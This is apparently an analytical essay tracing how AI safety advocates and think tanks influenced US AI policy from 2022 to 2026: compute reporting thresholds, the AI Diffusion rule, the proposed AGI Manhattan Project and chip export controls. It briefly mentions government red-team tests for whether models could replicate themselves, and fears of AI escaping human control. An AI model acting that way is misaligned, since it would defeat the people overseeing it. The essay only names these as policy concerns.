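President Biden's reporting order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order's threshold was 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23, a thousand times lower, for those trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies had to disclose their training plans, who held a model's weights, and how they protected the weights from theft. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm. According to the text in the Federal Register, these at first included tests of whether a model could help make biological weapons, find flaws in software, or replicate itself.

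On September 19, 2023, six weeks before the order, Jeff Alstott of RAND put six proposals to a Senate subcommittee. He had worked at the White House and on the National Security Council before joining RAND. In his testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), he suggested security requirements for companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, which he described as several times more than any earlier system had used. He wanted owners of clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips to report them, secure them and check the identity of customers running very large computations. He also asked for independent assessments before and during training, with the possibility of holding back a model that failed. The other proposals were a safe harbour for companies to share safety problems and two measures to stop people from ordering dangerous DNA.

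Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, later claimed that the order "captures all six". This is an exaggeration, made in a letter to Matheny that presents the order as part of a censorship campaign (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The order uses Alstott's threshold for models and, as he proposed, covers large clusters. But it only required companies to describe their security measures, whereas he would have required them to have such measures, and it required identity checks only for foreign customers. Companies had to report their own test results, but nobody gained the power to stop a model's release. The reporting section has no safe harbour. On DNA, the order worked mainly through conditions on federal research money.

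The cluster threshold also differed. An Nvidia H100 performs roughly 1 to 2 × 10^15 operations a second, depending on numerical precision. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would have reached only a tenth to a fifth of the 10^20 operations a second that triggered a report. Someone at the White House or the Commerce Department either disagreed with Alstott's number or started from another one.

The matching 10^26 is weaker evidence than it looks, since anyone who wanted to cover only the next generation of models might have chosen the same power of ten. Better evidence comes from people involved in the drafting. In December 2023 Politico reported that Alstott and others at RAND had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which contains the reporting rules. Cruz quotes that report and also notes that RAND's spokesman described the help as initial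 recommendations for some provisions. RAND and its critics therefore agree that it contributed but disagree about how much. By then RAND was under attack for its part in the order, so it was more likely to understate its role than to invent one.

RAND had also been developing these ideas for months. On April 19, 2023, Alstott emailed members of another philanthropic network a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesman told Politico that the plan was not finished, and that the year's gifts from Open Philanthropy had no bearing on RAND's recommendations. That may well be true, since Alstott had worked alongside Matheny in the White House before the gifts began and probably did not get his views on AI from a donor. The money may have mattered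 more by giving people like him time and assistants.

The White House would very likely have issued some order on AI in 2023 without RAND. ChatGPT had made AI a major political issue, and Sam Altman and several senators had called for licensing. Safety advocates probably had more influence on the choice to measure training runs and on the list of dangers to test for. Buchanan said in December 2024 that the administration's AI policy "was written by the same people", according to a transcript published by The Cipher Brief (2024), which supports the idea of a small group with great influence. But in the same answer he credited Alondra Nelson's team with the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote that blueprint, has called the effective altruists' fears "speculative science fiction", so "the same people" evidently included some who disagreed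 about which risks matter.

The reporting duty was contested and short-lived. According to the U.S. House of Representatives record, a member of Congress from South Carolina called it executive overreach and cited the attorneys general of 20 states, who thought the Defense Production Act did not authorize it. A week before President Trump rescinded the order, no existing model had passed the same threshold in the Diffusion rule, according to Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025). So the threshold probably affected only plans for future models while the order was in force.

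### The AI Diffusion rule

The AI Diffusion rule grew out of a practical problem with the China controls. In October 2023 BIS extended its licensing rules for AI chips beyond China to countries that might resell the chips or rent them to Chinese companies. According to Rhodium Group's *All In*, those rules already sorted countries into more and less trusted groups. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which wanted large numbers of chips and had close ties with China, now needed licences.

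Case-by-case licensing was slow. The Emirati company G42 had to negotiate for months, and to get its chips it sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed Huawei equipment and formed a partnership with Microsoft. Officials considered the deal a success but did not want to repeat it for every country. They designed the Diffusion rule to replace much of this bargaining with standard terms.

Under the rule, most countries outside the group of 18 partners could import about 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027, or twice that if they made an agreement with the United States. A company in one of these countries could get far more by meeting security standards and promising not to use the chips for abuses such as mass surveillance. American cloud companies could build abroad without separate licences if they kept at least half of their computing power in the United States, no more than a quarter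 outside the partner countries, and no more than 7% in any one country subject to the import limit. A company with a million chips, for example, could have put at most 70,000 of them in the United Arab Emirates.

The controls on model weights were lighter. They exempted any model whose developer had published its weights, and the threshold would rise as published models improved. Companies holding the weights of more powerful closed models would have had to meet security standards. Alstott had asked for a similar requirement in 2023, but the reporting order did not include one. RAND's ideas plausibly influenced the requirement, though an official worried only about Chinese spies would have wanted the same protection.

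Beyond that, there is little published evidence of who designed the rule. Carnegie Endowment describes a long and sometimes contentious debate between agencies, which left many compromises in the text. RAND published Lennart Heim's *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) the day after the rule came out. Heim had clearly been following the subject closely, but drafts had leaked, so a well-informed outsider could have prepared a guide in advance. Khan had an obvious opportunity to contribute through his job at Commerce, but that is not evidence that he did.

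The rule's stated aims were also mixed. Its architects wanted to keep both the American lead in AI and control of the data centres that run it, according to Just Security. A day after the announcement, Estevez told an audience at CSIS that the chip controls had "all been about impeding" China's ability to build dangerous large language models, according to The National (2025). He then listed military uses such as targeting and logistics. BIS had not described the controls that way in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, so hindsight may have shaped his summary. Still, it suggests that by 2025 the advocates' focus on the most capable models had become a normal part of how Commerce officials talked.

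Amodei, Pottinger and the House China committee supported the AI diffusion rule, and the committee urged the administration to go ahead with it. Nvidia and Oracle opposed it, arguing that countries facing limits would buy from Huawei instead. Oracle called it the most destructive rule in the history of the American technology industry. BIS began to rescind the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

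### How distinctive are limits on compute?

Restrictions on China are weak evidence of AI safety advocates' influence, because the Pentagon, the State Department and Republicans in Congress had all pressed for them before 2022. A requirement that American companies report their largest training runs is stronger evidence, since nothing in the ASML campaign or McCaul's letters led towards it, and the technology companies that warned of a race with China usually wanted fewer rules at home. The worry that a model might copy itself or escape human control comes even more clearly from AI safety research.

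The US government has restricted exports of fast computers based on their operations per second since the Cold War, so the performance limits in the October 2022 controls continued an old practice. Counting the total operations used to train a model was new, however, and came from research on how AI systems improve as developers train them with more compute.

Compute thresholds also have practical advantages that would appeal to any regulator. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper by Heim and Leonie Koessler, argues that compute is easy to measure early in a model's development and that outsiders can verify it. A high threshold also spares small companies. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations, and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) mentions proposals with compute or cost thresholds in California, New York and Michigan. Regulators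 might therefore have found the idea without safety advocates in Washington. But the same researchers were advising governments in several places, so the EU and California don't clearly show what regulators would have done without them.

If the thresholds for training runs are the clearest sign of the advocates' influence, that influence is best documented in a measure that mainly bound American companies. Only the part about foreign cloud customers was hawkish. In the Diffusion rule, the control on model weights fits the advocates' ideas better than the limits on chips do, because anyone trying to stop smuggling to China had reason to want the chip limits.

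### What money and posts can prove

Grants and jobs show that people had the means and opportunity to influence policy. They are much weaker evidence that the policy would have been different without them, because donors and the White House can both choose people who already share their views. Open Philanthropy backed Matheny because he already worried about the risks of new technology. Even the Washington Examiner, which is critical of the network, observes that donors often choose people who already agree with them.

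The grants mattered even when they went to people who already held these views. Matheny would have held the same views without the $55 million, but he could not have hired a team to spend two years working out which chipmaking machines China could not replace. The grants probably changed what people with these views knew, and how many of them were available for government jobs, more than they changed anyone's mind.

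In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues studied how often this sort of effort succeeds. They asked a random sample of Washington lobbyists about an issue each had recently worked on, which produced 98 issues, most of them obscure. They interviewed more than 300 people on all sides and followed each issue for four years from 1999. Policy did not change on about 60% of the issues, but where it did, the change was usually substantial. The side with more money was not much more likely to win, partly because existing policy already reflected powerful groups' past wins, and partly because rich and poor groups often worked on the same side.

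Given these findings, large grants are poor evidence of success. Nor is it safe to assume that a policy would have happened anyway, since most proposals go nowhere. If 40% of issues change within four years, the chance of change is about 12% a year. At that rate, a rule would take about eight years on average to be adopted, compared with two years in the earlier invented example, which used a 50% chance each year. Advocates who got such a rule adopted immediately would have had a very large effect.

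But the 12% is only a starting point. It counts any change of policy, including changes the lobbyists opposed. Many of the 98 issues also needed Congress's agreement, and opponents have many chances to block a bill there. By contrast, a few officials with the president's support can write an export control, and the October 2022 rule came out before companies could organise against it. The government had also been tightening chip restrictions for years, so the yearly odds of tougher rules on chipmaking equipment were surely well above 12%. Training thresholds had no such momentum, so 12% may be a better guide for them.

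Executive rules are also easier to reverse than the policies in Baumgartner's sample, where existing policy was hard to change and a group that won could usually expect to keep what it had won. The same things that make an executive rule easy for a small group to write make it easy for the next group to remove. President Trump ended the reporting order with a signature, and his administration dropped the Diffusion rule before its main requirements applied.

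Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt are more sceptical that anyone can measure influence case by case. Their 2011 essay, *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, reports no data of its own and draws on political history and their experience of the field. They argue that a good campaign can fail and a bad one succeed for reasons outside its control, that opponents adapt, and that results may take many years. They advise donors to judge an organisation's skill and reputation over a long period rather than credit it with particular laws. By that standard CSET and RAND look like successful investments, because officials kept hiring their staff and asking for their advice. But this does not show what officials would have done without that advice.

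Teles and Schmitt also warn that advocates' own accounts are unreliable, since groups want credit from their donors but may need to let politicians claim it in public. In October 2023, for example, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an executive action due the following week. By December, when the order was under attack, RAND's spokesman described its contribution as initial recommendations. Both statements may be accurate, but they give very different impressions of RAND's influence.

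## The proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project

The USCC's call for an AGI Manhattan Project is easier to trace than the chip rules, because a commissioner has said publicly that he proposed it. It is also a good test of the advocates' influence, because five months earlier Leopold Aschenbrenner, who came out of AI safety circles, had published an essay that predicted and favoured a government project to build AGI.

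### What the commission asked for

The commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch the authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress would also tell the Secretary of Defense to give a "DX rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". The Pentagon reserves this rating for a few programmes of the highest priority, and suppliers must fill DX-rated orders ahead of all others. A factory with only one large transformer ready, for example, would have to deliver it to a DX-rated data centre even if a shopping centre had ordered first. The full recommendation, in the USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), sets no budget or deadline and includes no work on keeping an AGI under human control.

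The proposal came first among the ten recommendations that the commissioners considered most important. All 12 commissioners voted for the report after six hearings with 59 witnesses, according to the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Because the report contained 32 recommendations, the unanimous vote does not show how much each commissioner cared about AGI, but no commissioner opposed the proposal strongly enough to vote against the whole report.

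Commissioner Michael Kuiken had in mind something closer to a very large procurement programme than the secret government laboratories the name may suggest. He told Axios that even the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme "were all contracts with industry".

### The evidence that China was racing

When the report came out, Commissioner Jacob Helberg said that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong 2024, *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, Reuters). The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the report's 793 pages for evidence of this and found none. He found only a few mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending the American project. He is right about the chapter on emerging technologies, which discusses AI for more than twenty pages without returning to AGI.

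That chapter mostly describes an American lead. It cites an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind the leaders in mass-producing the most advanced processors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 67% of the world cloud market, and the three largest Chinese companies held about 8%. Alibaba's chairman said in April 2024 that Chinese AI firms were at least two years behind American ones. By June, however, some analysts thought two Chinese models had matched OpenAI's GPT-4 on some measures.

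The commission documents China's ambitions in AI, citing its 2017 AI plan, a target of raising national computing power by half between 2023 and 2025, and military contracts for AI. But a government can want all of this without trying to build AGI. Lovely pointed out that the 2017 plan's economic targets look like ordinary industrial growth, far below what one would expect from a country planning to build machines as capable as people. However, the plan was seven years old by 2024, so it is weak evidence for either side about China's intentions that year.

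Lovely also found technical mistakes. The chapter refers to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and calls OpenAI "a closed model" when it is a company. These errors suggest that no AI specialist checked the draft closely, but they have no bearing on what China was doing. The definition of AGI is a more serious problem. It covers systems "as good as or better than" people, but then says they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. These are different thresholds, so officials could not use the definition to tell when the programme had succeeded.

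The commissioners received classified briefings and could put material in a classified annex, so they may have seen evidence of a Chinese AGI project that was not in the public report and that Lovely could not see. Kuiken's account makes this less likely, because he told Axios that he had urged his colleagues to assume China could surprise them at any time, rather than wait for intelligence agencies to announce that it was ahead. He repeated the argument in May 2025, when The Washington Times (2025) quoted him: "I assume that their best is behind the curtain."

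This argument for acting under uncertainty does not need evidence of a Chinese AGI project. Its other premise is that coming second would be disastrous. Kuiken said that if China reached AGI first, the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" (The Washington Times, 2024). Someone who accepts both premises will want an American project whether China is behind, level or ahead. The argument's weakness is that missing evidence can never count against it, and a Chinese official could use the same reasoning about the United States.

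In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, called the timing "really quite helpful". DeepSeek's success suggested that the commission had underestimated Chinese companies, but it was not evidence of a state programme to build AGI.

### Where the idea came from

The best-documented link is Kuiken himself, who told Axios about the moment "when I put this idea on the table". He was not yet on the commission on February 1, 2024, according to the member list in the USCC hearing transcript *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024). The commission's report was current as of October 11, so he probably made the proposal between those dates.

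Aschenbrenner published his essay "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. He had worked for a fund with close ties to effective altruism and then on OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems smarter than people. He argued that AGI was plausible by 2027 and predicted that the government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought no start-up could be trusted to protect such a system from foreign spies or to decide alone how to use it. He expected the project to work through something like defence contracts with AI laboratories and cloud companies, an arrangement close to what the commission proposed.

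The essay was widely read, and Ivanka Trump recommended it on social media in September 2024. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how such a project might work, says that people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years before Aschenbrenner brought it into the mainstream. Kuiken could easily have come across the essay, and it came out early enough to have been his source.

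But nothing public shows that it was. Kuiken did not mention Aschenbrenner in the Axios interview, and he would not have needed an essay to think of defence contracts. He had spent more than 12 years on the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee before becoming Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's national security adviser, according to a biography published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The DX rating in particular looks like an idea from someone who knew Pentagon procurement.

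The two proposals also differ on safety. Aschenbrenner wanted a secure American lead partly so that the United States could slow down and make its systems safe. The commission kept the call for a race to AGI but left out the safety argument. When Axios asked about losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged "risks along the way" but said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese. If he took the idea from Aschenbrenner, any China hawk could have supplied the part he used, so safety advocates can be credited with less of the proposal.

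Kuiken had other chances to hear about AGI. He helped run the Senate's AI forums in 2023, and he is an adviser to the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which Eric Schmidt founded with Yll Bajraktari in 2021. Bajraktari told one of those forums, in *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*, that SCSP existed to strengthen American competitiveness. SCSP's *Artificial Intelligence* says that AGI could arrive "as soon as 2025-2027", much the same forecast as Aschenbrenner's. Kuiken could therefore have learned to take AGI seriously from defence-minded people he already knew, but this evidence doesn't show when he did, or that anyone at SCSP suggested a Manhattan Project.

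Helberg is a documented supporter of the proposal, but the public record does not show that he wrote it. He was senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which could expect to benefit from large new AI contracts. He had also been arguing for American dominance before the essay appeared. As co-chair of the February hearing, he said that "parity means the West is losing" and called technology dominance "our north star". A year later, Kuiken described the AGI programme as a "strategic North Star project". The phrase is common in Washington, so the match is only weak evidence that Kuiken was drawing on ideas already familiar on the commission.

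The idea of an AGI Manhattan Project dates back to at least 2017. That year, Sam Altman asked for government money and told intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", according to a *New Yorker* investigation summarised in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026). Intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme, and one official called the claim a "sales pitch". Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* reports that Altman made the claim repeatedly. It also describes another OpenAI plan to get money from rival governments, which Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, compared to a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation would have to pay. OpenAI dropped that plan after some employees threatened to quit.

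No public evidence connects the 2017 pitch to the 2024 recommendation. They were seven years apart, and Altman was asking for help for one company. But the episode does show that anyone who followed the industry could have encountered the comparison. Andrew Marantz, a *New Yorker* reporter, said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that Altman had used Manhattan Project analogies since before OpenAI existed. In a 2015 email to Elon Musk, Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" after saying that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing the technology. So fear of AI helped spread the comparison, but by 2024 people with quite different motives were using it.

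### Who testified

The testimonies the commission heard are another possible sign of the advocates' influence. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum went through the report's list of them and found only one organisation close to the movement, CSET, which had given two. The commenter skimmed both and thought their tone leaned slightly towards a race, but found no clear call for one.

The February hearing allows a partial check. It was the hearing most directly about emerging technology, and the chapter containing the recommendation draws on it. Its nine witnesses included two from CSET, two from RAND and one from CNAS. The commenter did not count RAND, but Open Philanthropy had funded both RAND and CSET, so four of the nine came from institutions in the advocates' middle circle. That is a much larger share than two names among 59.

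The CSET and RAND witnesses are unlikely sources for the proposal because none of their panels was about AGI. One of the two CSET researchers spoke on a panel about Chinese information technology in the United States. The testimony CSET published from the other, Ngor Luong, covered investment, the main institutions developing AI commercially in China, and Chinese regulation. The RAND witnesses sat on a panel about the Chinese military's use of AI and quantum technology.

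The commission also cited CSET's research, often for findings that made China look weaker. In the chapter, CSET researchers report that a new Huawei AI chip had improved less than advertised and that most of China's state investment funds fall short of their ambitions. Their count of Chinese military AI contracts makes China look stronger, but the commission warns that those figures are limited and out of date. If the commissioners had relied mainly on CSET's evidence, they would have had less reason to think China was about to reach AGI.

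A witness list does not record private meetings, staff contacts or essays that commissioners read. The evidence for influence through those channels is mostly rumour. One effective altruist had heard that senior people in policy groups close to Open Philanthropy broadly agreed with Aschenbrenner about China, but gave this about a 50% chance of being true. Even if it were true, agreeing with him about China would not mean wanting an AGI Manhattan Project, and the rumour does not involve the commission.

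It is well established that Kuiken wrote the recommendation and Helberg supported it. It is plausible that Aschenbrenner influenced them, but the evidence for this is timing. A draft of the recommendation from before June 2024 would rule out his essay as its source, while the evidence of influence would be much stronger if Kuiken had recommended the essay to his colleagues in a note.

### What came of it

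Only Congress could turn the proposal into policy. In February 2025 Axios expected work on specific legislation to pick up. Congress has not created the programme, though its defence authorisation act of December 2025 required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to study the future of advanced AI, including AGI.

This failure is weak evidence about the strength of the proposal's backers. At the rate of change implied by Baumgartner's study of lobbying, policy on a typical issue would have a 77% chance of being unchanged after two years. A proposal to spend enormous sums on one technology would normally be even less likely to succeed.

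On November 24, 2025, President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which he described as comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order directed the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform, train AI models on that data, and use the models to speed up research in fields such as fusion, materials and biotechnology. AI companies joined as partners.

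Genesis resembles the commission's proposal in how it describes itself and in its reliance on private companies, but its purpose is to use AI for science, and it does not set AGI as a goal. The president also created it by order, without a new programme from Congress, and gave the central role to the Energy Department.

Genesis more likely grew out of Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology, an initiative the Energy Department proposed in July 2024, four months before the commission reported. Like Genesis, it would have used the national laboratories' data and supercomputers to build AI models for research. Two senators introduced a bill to authorise it that month. The department had its own reasons to talk about the Manhattan Project, since some of its laboratories, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, began as part of it. The commission may have made the comparison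 more fashionable, but Genesis probably didn't depend on the commission for anything else.

By 2026 the administration had adopted grander language. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence", under the heading "Era of Super Intelligence". Days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it cannot be the programme that the commission asked Congress to establish, although its name sounds like that proposal.

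In August 2026, Kuiken, by then vice chair, called a national data strategy the commission's most important recommendation, as quoted in 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), a Chinese report of a Reuters interview. He was presenting a study of China's use of data at the time, so the remark may not mean he had given up on the AGI project.

### Opposition from people worried about AI

Safety-minded writers criticized the proposal almost immediately. "The Manhattan Trap", published by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman around the turn of 2025, argued that the reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to. If superintelligence would give its owner overwhelming military power, a rival has good reason to attack before the other side finishes building it. The more powerful the technology, the worse it would also be to lose control of it by rushing.

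Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a related case in "Superintelligence Strategy", a March 2025 paper he wrote with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. "Superintelligence Strategy" argued that China would notice the project's enormous data centres and try to steal its results or sabotage it before it gave the United States a decisive lead. Schmidt and Wang had both spent years urging Washington to compete harder with China. Schmidt's co-authorship makes him a less likely source for Kuiken's proposal, although he could have changed his mind after November 2024, and SCSP's staff may not have agreed with him.

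These objections make it hard to treat the advocates as a single force behind the recommendation. Aschenbrenner may have helped inspire it, and Hendrycks and others may have helped keep it from becoming law. But there is no good evidence that Congress listened to either side, and the cost alone would have deterred many members.

If the commission would never have made its recommendation without Aschenbrenner, which is a generous assumption, then he had a large influence on the commission but, through it, almost no effect so far on federal AI spending. The recommendation was therefore a smaller success for the advocates than the chip controls, which within days changed what companies could sell.

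The recommendation could still have had indirect effects. It let later writers cite an official body when discussing a national AGI project, as *America's Superintelligence Project* does, and it may have made AGI a more respectable subject in Congress. It could also have persuaded some Chinese officials that the United States meant to race, whether or not Congress funded the project.

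## What happened when the officials changed in 2025 and 2026

The officials who designed the October 2022 controls left the White House with President Biden in January 2025. Their successors did not share their worries about AI, and some later attacked effective altruism by name. If hawkish AI policy depended on safety-motivated advocates inside the government, it should have weakened after they left.

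If the controls depended on the advocates, they should have weakened after the advocates left, and no new ones should have appeared. If other officials wanted the same policies anyway, the controls should have persisted and grown. Many people in Washington expected them to grow. A former Commerce official told The Wire China of "a pretty unified sense" that the new administration would be more stringent, especially towards China.

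These predictions are about keeping a policy, which may take different people from creating it. Suppose Ash writes the minister's chip ban and closes down a year later. If the ban survives, that is weak evidence that someone else would have written it, because officials may have got used to enforcing it and legislators who would never have thought of it may now defend it. If the ban collapses, few powerful people can have cared about it, which makes it less likely that anyone else would have written it.

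### The record to the summer of 2026

President Trump rescinded Biden's reporting order on his first day. The AI Diffusion rule lasted until May 2025, when David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, posted that it "must go" for America to win the AI race. Five days later the Commerce Department announced that it was dropping the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the department promised to replace the rule and not to enforce it in the meantime, but left the replacement's contents largely open. The rule's text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months.

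The policy on the H20 chip is harder to classify as a loosening or a tightening. Nvidia had designed the chip to stay within the 2023 limits, and the Biden administration never banned it. The Trump administration banned it in April 2025, along with a similar AMD chip, and in August agreed to license both in return for 15% of the sales. By the end of that month officials had not written the 15% into any rule, and Nvidia's finance chief said that some licences would let the company ship chips without paying it. A Trump official argued that the result was still stricter than Biden's policy, because the H20 now needed a licence. Former Biden officials said they would eventually have banned it.

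In May 2025 the administration restricted sales of chip-design software to China, as Michael McCaul and Tom Cotton had asked in 2021. But they had wanted to keep the software from the Chinese military, while the administration was retaliating for China's suspension of rare-earth exports. It lifted the restrictions in July, once Beijing agreed to resume some of those exports.

The administration mostly tightened controls on chipmaking equipment. A rule of August 29, 2025 required Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix to get individual licences to send equipment to their subsidiaries in China, and the government applied a similar restriction to TSMC. The administration's AI plan, published that July, recommended new controls on the components of chipmaking machines and did not call for removing any existing control.

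The largest loosening came in December 2025, when Trump said he would license sales of the H200, a far more capable chip than the H20. According to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026), officials decide each application separately, exports to China may not exceed half the volume sold to American customers, sellers must check their buyers to prevent military use, and the government takes 25% of the price. No chips had been shipped by late February 2026, while American security reviews and Chinese import rules were pending. In May, the Commerce Department approved sales of certain advanced Nvidia chips to ten Chinese companies, according to a Reuters report cited in *What did Trump admin know about Nvidia spy claims?* (Cameron, 2026).

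The administration still withheld Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are a generation ahead of the H200. It still wanted to keep a lead, but had given up Jake Sullivan's aim of making that lead as large as possible.

Enforcement against individual companies also slowed. The Commerce Department added nobody to the Entity List for more than a year, according to Curi and Caputo's review of the Federal Register in *Scoop* (2026). In December 2024 it had added 140 companies at once.

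| Date | Action | China's access to chips and tools |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Ban on H20 sales | Tighter |
| May 2025 | End of enforcement of the Diffusion rule | Looser, through other countries |
| May to July 2025 | Controls on chip-design software, then withdrawal | Tighter, then as before |
| August 2025 | H20 licences for 15% of sales | Looser |
| August 2025 | Individual licences for foreign companies' Chinese factories | Tighter |
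| December 2025 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres serving Chinese companies | Tighter |
| December 2026 | Bill to ban Blackwell sales close to passage | Tighter, if enacted |

### The Nvidia affair and the rule on remote use

The November 2026 tightening came during a scandal. Over the weekend of November 7, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told employees he had had an extramarital affair. Press reports linked him to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips since June 2024. American intelligence officials had raised concerns that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited her. Trump said Huang had told him he had no idea she was a spy, and that he believed Huang. Huang resigned on November 12. By November 23 he had returned to the job, according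 to AFP's *AI and spies* (2026).

For export policy, the important question was whether Megaspeed had passed chips to China. Greenwood and Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* that the Commerce and Justice departments said they had been investigating the company since 2024. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, and the Justice Department later took over the case as a criminal investigation. Megaspeed has said there is no evidence that it exported chips illegally. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) notes that most of the account comes from unnamed officials and that no charges were public by December 1.

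Curi and Caputo's sources say that White House and intelligence officials had pressed the Commerce Department to act against Megaspeed since autumn 2025. They say Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick resisted because he feared escalating the trade war with China. They also say Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confronted Lutnick about it in the White House Situation Room, which the Commerce Department denies.

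Bessent has described the underlying disagreement on the record. On November 13 he said on television that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had favoured listing Megaspeed for months, but that Commerce "has the pen". In *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*, Catalini and Rugaber (2026) called this an unusually public rebuke. Bessent added that Trump wanted China to receive no Nvidia chip above the H100, which is hard to reconcile with the licences for its successor, the H200.

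Two days later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on the remote use of advanced chips. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. That is an odd way for an agency to describe its own rule, and it supports Bessent's account of who had wanted action.

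The rule took effect on November 19. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about a thousand trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of roughly 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 H100s. Jeff Alstott's 2023 proposal for checking cloud customers applied to clusters of 10,000 chips or more.

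Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. It formally removes most of the Diffusion rule, including the control on model weights.

Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls this the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal, and the timing fits. The Commerce Department had resisted action on Megaspeed for about a year, but issued a rule written by its opponents in the cabinet about a week after Huang's admission. The rule's content probably did not come from the scandal, because a week is very little time to write new limits for data centres, revise the list of countries, tighten the checks on chip factories and dismantle an older rule. Morrison Foerster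 also says that people had generally anticipated some of the changes, but not others.

More likely, officials had already prepared much of the rule, and the scandal weakened the department that was blocking it. The scandal would then explain why the rule appeared in November but not what it contained. A draft from before November would support this account, while evidence that drafting began after Huang's admission would suggest that the scandal mattered much more.

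On November 21, Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and did not ask for more, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

### Who wanted the new measures

No safety-motivated advocate had a known part in the November rule. The Treasury under Bessent and the National Security Council under Marco Rubio wrote it. Rubio, by then both Secretary of State and national security adviser, had overseen an intelligence memo on Megaspeed that reached Lutnick in May 2026. Before October 2022, as a senator, he had co-signed the letters demanding tougher treatment of SMIC. He was pressing the same department on the same subject six years after the first letter.

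The idea of controlling rented chips has an older connection to the advocates. Saif Khan described renting as a "backdoor" in his January 2021 paper for CSET, and Biden's reporting order required the Commerce Department to propose rules on foreign cloud customers. But an official who had read the file on Megaspeed could have seen the problem without a think-tank paper.

The rule also weakens a clue about the 2022 drafters' motives. They left Chinese companies free to rent chips abroad, which seemed to fit worry about the Chinese military better than worry about AGI. Officials with no known fear of AGI have now closed that gap. Whether officials close it may depend less on their motives than on their legal powers and how much renting has already happened.

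The evidence from Congress is more mixed. In July 2026 legislators moved three export-control measures into the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The centrepiece, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Jim Banks, who champions the act in the Senate, had hosted a Horizon fellow. Another fellow had worked on export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which advanced a set of export-control bills in April 2026.

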